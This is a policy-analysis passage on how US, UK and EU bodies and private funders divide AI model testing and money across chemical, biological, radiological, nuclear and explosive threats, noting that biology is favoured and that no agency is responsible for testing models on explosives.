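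The US government's main AI testing body has already narrowed the list of CBRNe threats it focuses on. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restructured it in June 2025 and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to a House Science Committee hearing document (2026). Its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), now calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. NIST says the center's mandate is still to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". That wording allows for other threats but does not mention radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons.

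The word "demonstrable" may favour biology, because a risk that nobody has tested is hard to demonstrate. OpenAI's requirement that a tracked risk be measurable favours biology in much the same way.

Published results have been narrower than the mandate. The American and British institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before the companies released them in late 2024. Both public reports covered biology, cybersecurity and software development, and the Claude report also covered safeguards, but neither had a section on chemical weapons. These tests are now old, and the institutes may have done unpublished chemical work, but the reports show that biology came first in practice even when official statements paired it with chemistry.

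The centre has since gained access to more models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026) announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that provide for testing before release. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continue in revised form, so the centre can examine models from five leading American developers. The number of weapon types it can test them for depends on its staff. Congress allowed its predecessor up to $10 million for the 2024 fiscal year to cover all its work, including cybersecurity and standards as well as weapons testing.

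Britain's AI Security Institute has had much more money. The government gave the taskforce that became the institute an initial £100 million in 2023. One team handles chemical and biological misuse together, while others work on cybersecurity, safeguards and control of AI systems. The institute has no comparable public programme on nuclear, radiological or explosive weapons. When ministers renamed it in February 2025, they listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime among its concerns, and announced closer work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, whose Porton Down site has hosted chemical and biological defence research for decades. The laboratory's expertise in both fields makes it easier for the institute to keep chemistry in its programme.

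The combined team can also set priorities more easily, because one manager can compare a month of work on nerve agents with a month on viruses and move people when a model improves faster in one field. The team would not have the same reason to compare either with explosives.

### Why nuclear tests went elsewhere

In October 2024 President Biden signed a national security memorandum that divided AI model testing between agencies. According to Wccftech's *Biden Admin Releases Sweeping Set Of Actions To Protect AI Misuse*, the AI Safety Institute would test whether at least two models could help with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons, among other dangers. The Department of Energy would test for nuclear and radiological risks through the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA).

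US law treats most information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment someone produces it, and the NNSA's laboratories already employ people cleared to work with it. NIST describes its centre's tests as unclassified, so the centre would be unable to check many of a model's answers about nuclear weapon design, as OpenAI was with o1.

Secrecy is a weaker explanation for why the NNSA also handles radiological risks. The design of a dirty bomb is not protected in the same way as that of a nuclear weapon, and the main difficulty is getting the radioactive material. The NNSA is still a sensible choice because it also helps hospitals and companies secure their radioactive sources. But the two risks ended up together because the same agency knew about both, and an agency that considers nuclear weapons its central task may give radiological tests little time. Amazon found that its model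 gave meaningful help only with radiological plans, which is a reason to check that these tests get enough time.

A company can cover a field without hiring its own weapons designers by working with a government agency. In August 2025, Anthropic and the NNSA announced that they had built a classifier to tell dangerous nuclear conversations from harmless ones. The agency supplied indicators of concern, and Anthropic generated artificial conversations and trained the classifier. In early tests, the classifier labeled 96% of the artificial conversations correctly. Artificial conversations are easier to judge than real ones, so this result is little evidence of whether the classifier would catch a determined state scientist. Still, neither side had to give the other its secrets or its users' conversations, and the work took only a small amount of specialists' scarce time.

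Neither the memorandum nor the centre's mandate makes an equivalent arrangement for explosives. The US government has the expertise, as the FBI examines improvised bombs from around the world and the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives investigates bombings at home. But one of them would have to be assigned to test models, as the memorandum assigned the NNSA. In November 2024 the AI Safety Institute set up a taskforce to connect specialists across departments. Its announced subjects included nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological security and conventional military capabilities, but homemade bombs don't fit neatly into any of these.

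Europe has the opposite problem, with a broad legal text and a small staff to apply it. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the independent experts who led the drafting called for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. They praised its staff but said they were few and under constant deadlines, so no one was assigned to follow developments at the frontier of AI. The experts contrasted this with Britain, which had recruited specialists from leading AI companies even though its institute had no regulation to enforce. An office in that position will struggle to notice if a developer's CBRN evaluation consists almost entirely of biology.

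### Public budgets for weapons, and the small part for AI

Most public spending on these weapons has nothing to do with AI models. The Pentagon's Cooperative Threat Reduction programme, which the Defense Threat Reduction Agency runs, helps other countries secure or destroy dangerous materials. It began in 1991 with the nuclear weapons of the collapsing Soviet Union. For the 2024 fiscal year Congress authorised $351 million for it, divided as follows:

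| Purpose | Millions of dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Biological threats | 228.0 | 65% |
| Preventing proliferation | 46.3 | 13% |
| Nuclear security | 19.4 | 6% |
| Chemical weapons destruction | 16.4 | 5% |
| Eliminating missiles and other strategic arms | 6.8 | 2% |
| Assessments and administration | 34.0 | 10% |

A programme created for nuclear weapons now spends almost two-thirds of its money on biology, mainly on safer laboratories and disease surveillance abroad. Biology's share is high partly because other work was finished, so it may overstate the official preference for concentrating on biology. Once a country has destroyed its missiles or nerve agents, the programme has less to pay for, whereas laboratories and outbreaks need attention every year. The administration asked for about $283 million for the whole programme in the 2026 fiscal year, roughly a fifth less than Congress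 had authorised for 2024.

Chemical weapons also look less neglected when the Pentagon's other accounts are included. For the same 2024 fiscal year, Congress authorised about $1.1 billion to destroy America's own chemical weapons, nearly five times the biological share of the threat reduction programme. Crews had already destroyed the last of the declared stockpile in July 2023, and the remaining work was largely closing the plants. Congress authorised the money because of a treaty obligation and the cost of dismantling dangerous buildings, so the amount is not evidence of how likely officials thought a chemical attack was.

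The Chemical and Biological Defense Program, which equips American forces with detectors, protective clothing, vaccines and treatments, receives more than $1 billion a year. Some of that money funds the use of AI for defence. For example, the Pentagon and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory have used AI and supercomputers to redesign antibodies to work against new variants of a virus. This could reduce the harm from an AI-assisted attack, but it does not make chatbots safer.

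The Department of Homeland Security's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office once covered nearly the whole range of CBRNe threats. With a budget of about $400 million a year, it bought radiation detectors for ports and ran a network that samples city air for biological agents. It also wrote the department's 2024 report on AI and CBRN threats. In its budget request for fiscal year 2026, the administration proposed breaking up the office and moving its work to other parts of the department, and Mauroni describes the office as defunct. The detectors can keep working under new managers, but AI policy may lose more from the breakup of a staff whose job was to look at several kinds of weapons together.

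Budgets for testing AI models are tiny by comparison. The AI Safety Institute could receive at most $10 million in 2024, about 4% of the biological line in the threat reduction table, and weapons were only one of the subjects it covered. A government could therefore add a chemical or explosives team without noticeably reducing funds for pandemic preparedness. Within the institute, however, hiring five more specialists in one field could easily mean having five fewer in another.

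### Private funders favour biology

Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025, has been one of the largest private funders of work on catastrophic pandemics. In 2017 it gave the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security $16 million over three years. Researchers from the centre later wrote the main papers in favour of concentrating AI evaluations on pandemic risks. The grant shows how an early funding decision can determine which field has people ready to write about AI, though it does not make their argument wrong.

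The funder based its priorities on a ranking of possible catastrophes, which it published in 2015. The ranking was based on how much harm each catastrophe could do, how much other funders were already spending on it and what a new funder could achieve. Biosecurity came out near the top. Nuclear weapons ranked lower, partly because other foundations already supported work on them. That reason has weakened since the MacArthur Foundation, one of the largest of those donors, announced in 2021 that it would leave the field.

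Other funders settle the question in their charters. Sentinel Bio exists to prevent biological catastrophes, so its staff can weigh DNA screening against better masks, but not against work on dirty bombs. A specialised fund can judge biological proposals well, but if most new funds specialise in biology, total funding may lean further towards it than any one donor intended.

AI companies have also funded biosecurity. The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund started in October 2023 with more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists. It later invited proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity and the evaluation of AI agents, but made no similar call for work on chemical, radiological or explosive threats. In November 2025, OpenAI led a $15 million investment in Red Queen Bio, a company that develops defences against AI-enabled biological threats.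 That investment is larger than the original AI Safety Fund, though OpenAI may recover some of its money.

In 2024 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) opened a small research challenge for projects that use AI to help enforce the ban on chemical weapons. Such projects may help inspectors recognise a dangerous compound or a suspicious shipment, but they do not test whether a commercial chatbot would help a poisoner. A grant for a chemical uplift study would fund that test.

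### How the choices get made

Attacks in the 1990s led the United States to prepare for a wider range of weapons. After the Tokyo sarin attack and the Oklahoma City bombing, both in 1995, Congress passed a law in 1996 that paid to train emergency workers in 120 cities to deal with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The anthrax letters of 2001 shifted attention towards biological threats, and spending on biodefence rose by billions of dollars. Neither change required a new estimate of which weapon would kill the most people. Interest in AI and biology grew in a similar way after 2023, when Casagrande carried his test tubes into a government building. A comparable demonstration with a nerve agent might have led officials to hire more chemists.

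Existing expertise has had a steadier influence. The NNSA was given the job of testing AI models for nuclear risks because it held the nuclear secrets, and Britain's institute could work on chemical risks with help from Porton Down. This is efficient, because it would make no sense to build a new nuclear laboratory just to test chatbots. It also means that a threat no agency is clearly suited to handle, such as a homemade bomb, can appear in a national plan without anyone being responsible for it.

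Governments have sometimes compared the weapons directly, but Britain's National Risk Register groups CBRN attacks by size, as smaller, medium or larger. The register estimates the likelihood and impact of many emergencies, but readers can't use it to tell whether ministers should worry more about a virus or a nerve agent.

From 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security produced classified assessments of biological terrorism, and later added chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons so that officials could compare the threats. In 2008 a committee of the National Academies strongly criticised the biological model, partly because it assigned fixed probabilities to terrorists' choices, although attackers adapt to defences. In 2012 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the department still needed clearer guidance on how its planners should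 use the results.

A new comparison that included AI would need uplift figures for every category, and no single agency can produce them all. NIST's centre can supply unclassified results on biology and chemistry, while the NNSA holds the nuclear and radiological results. Somebody would first have to commission the tests for explosives.
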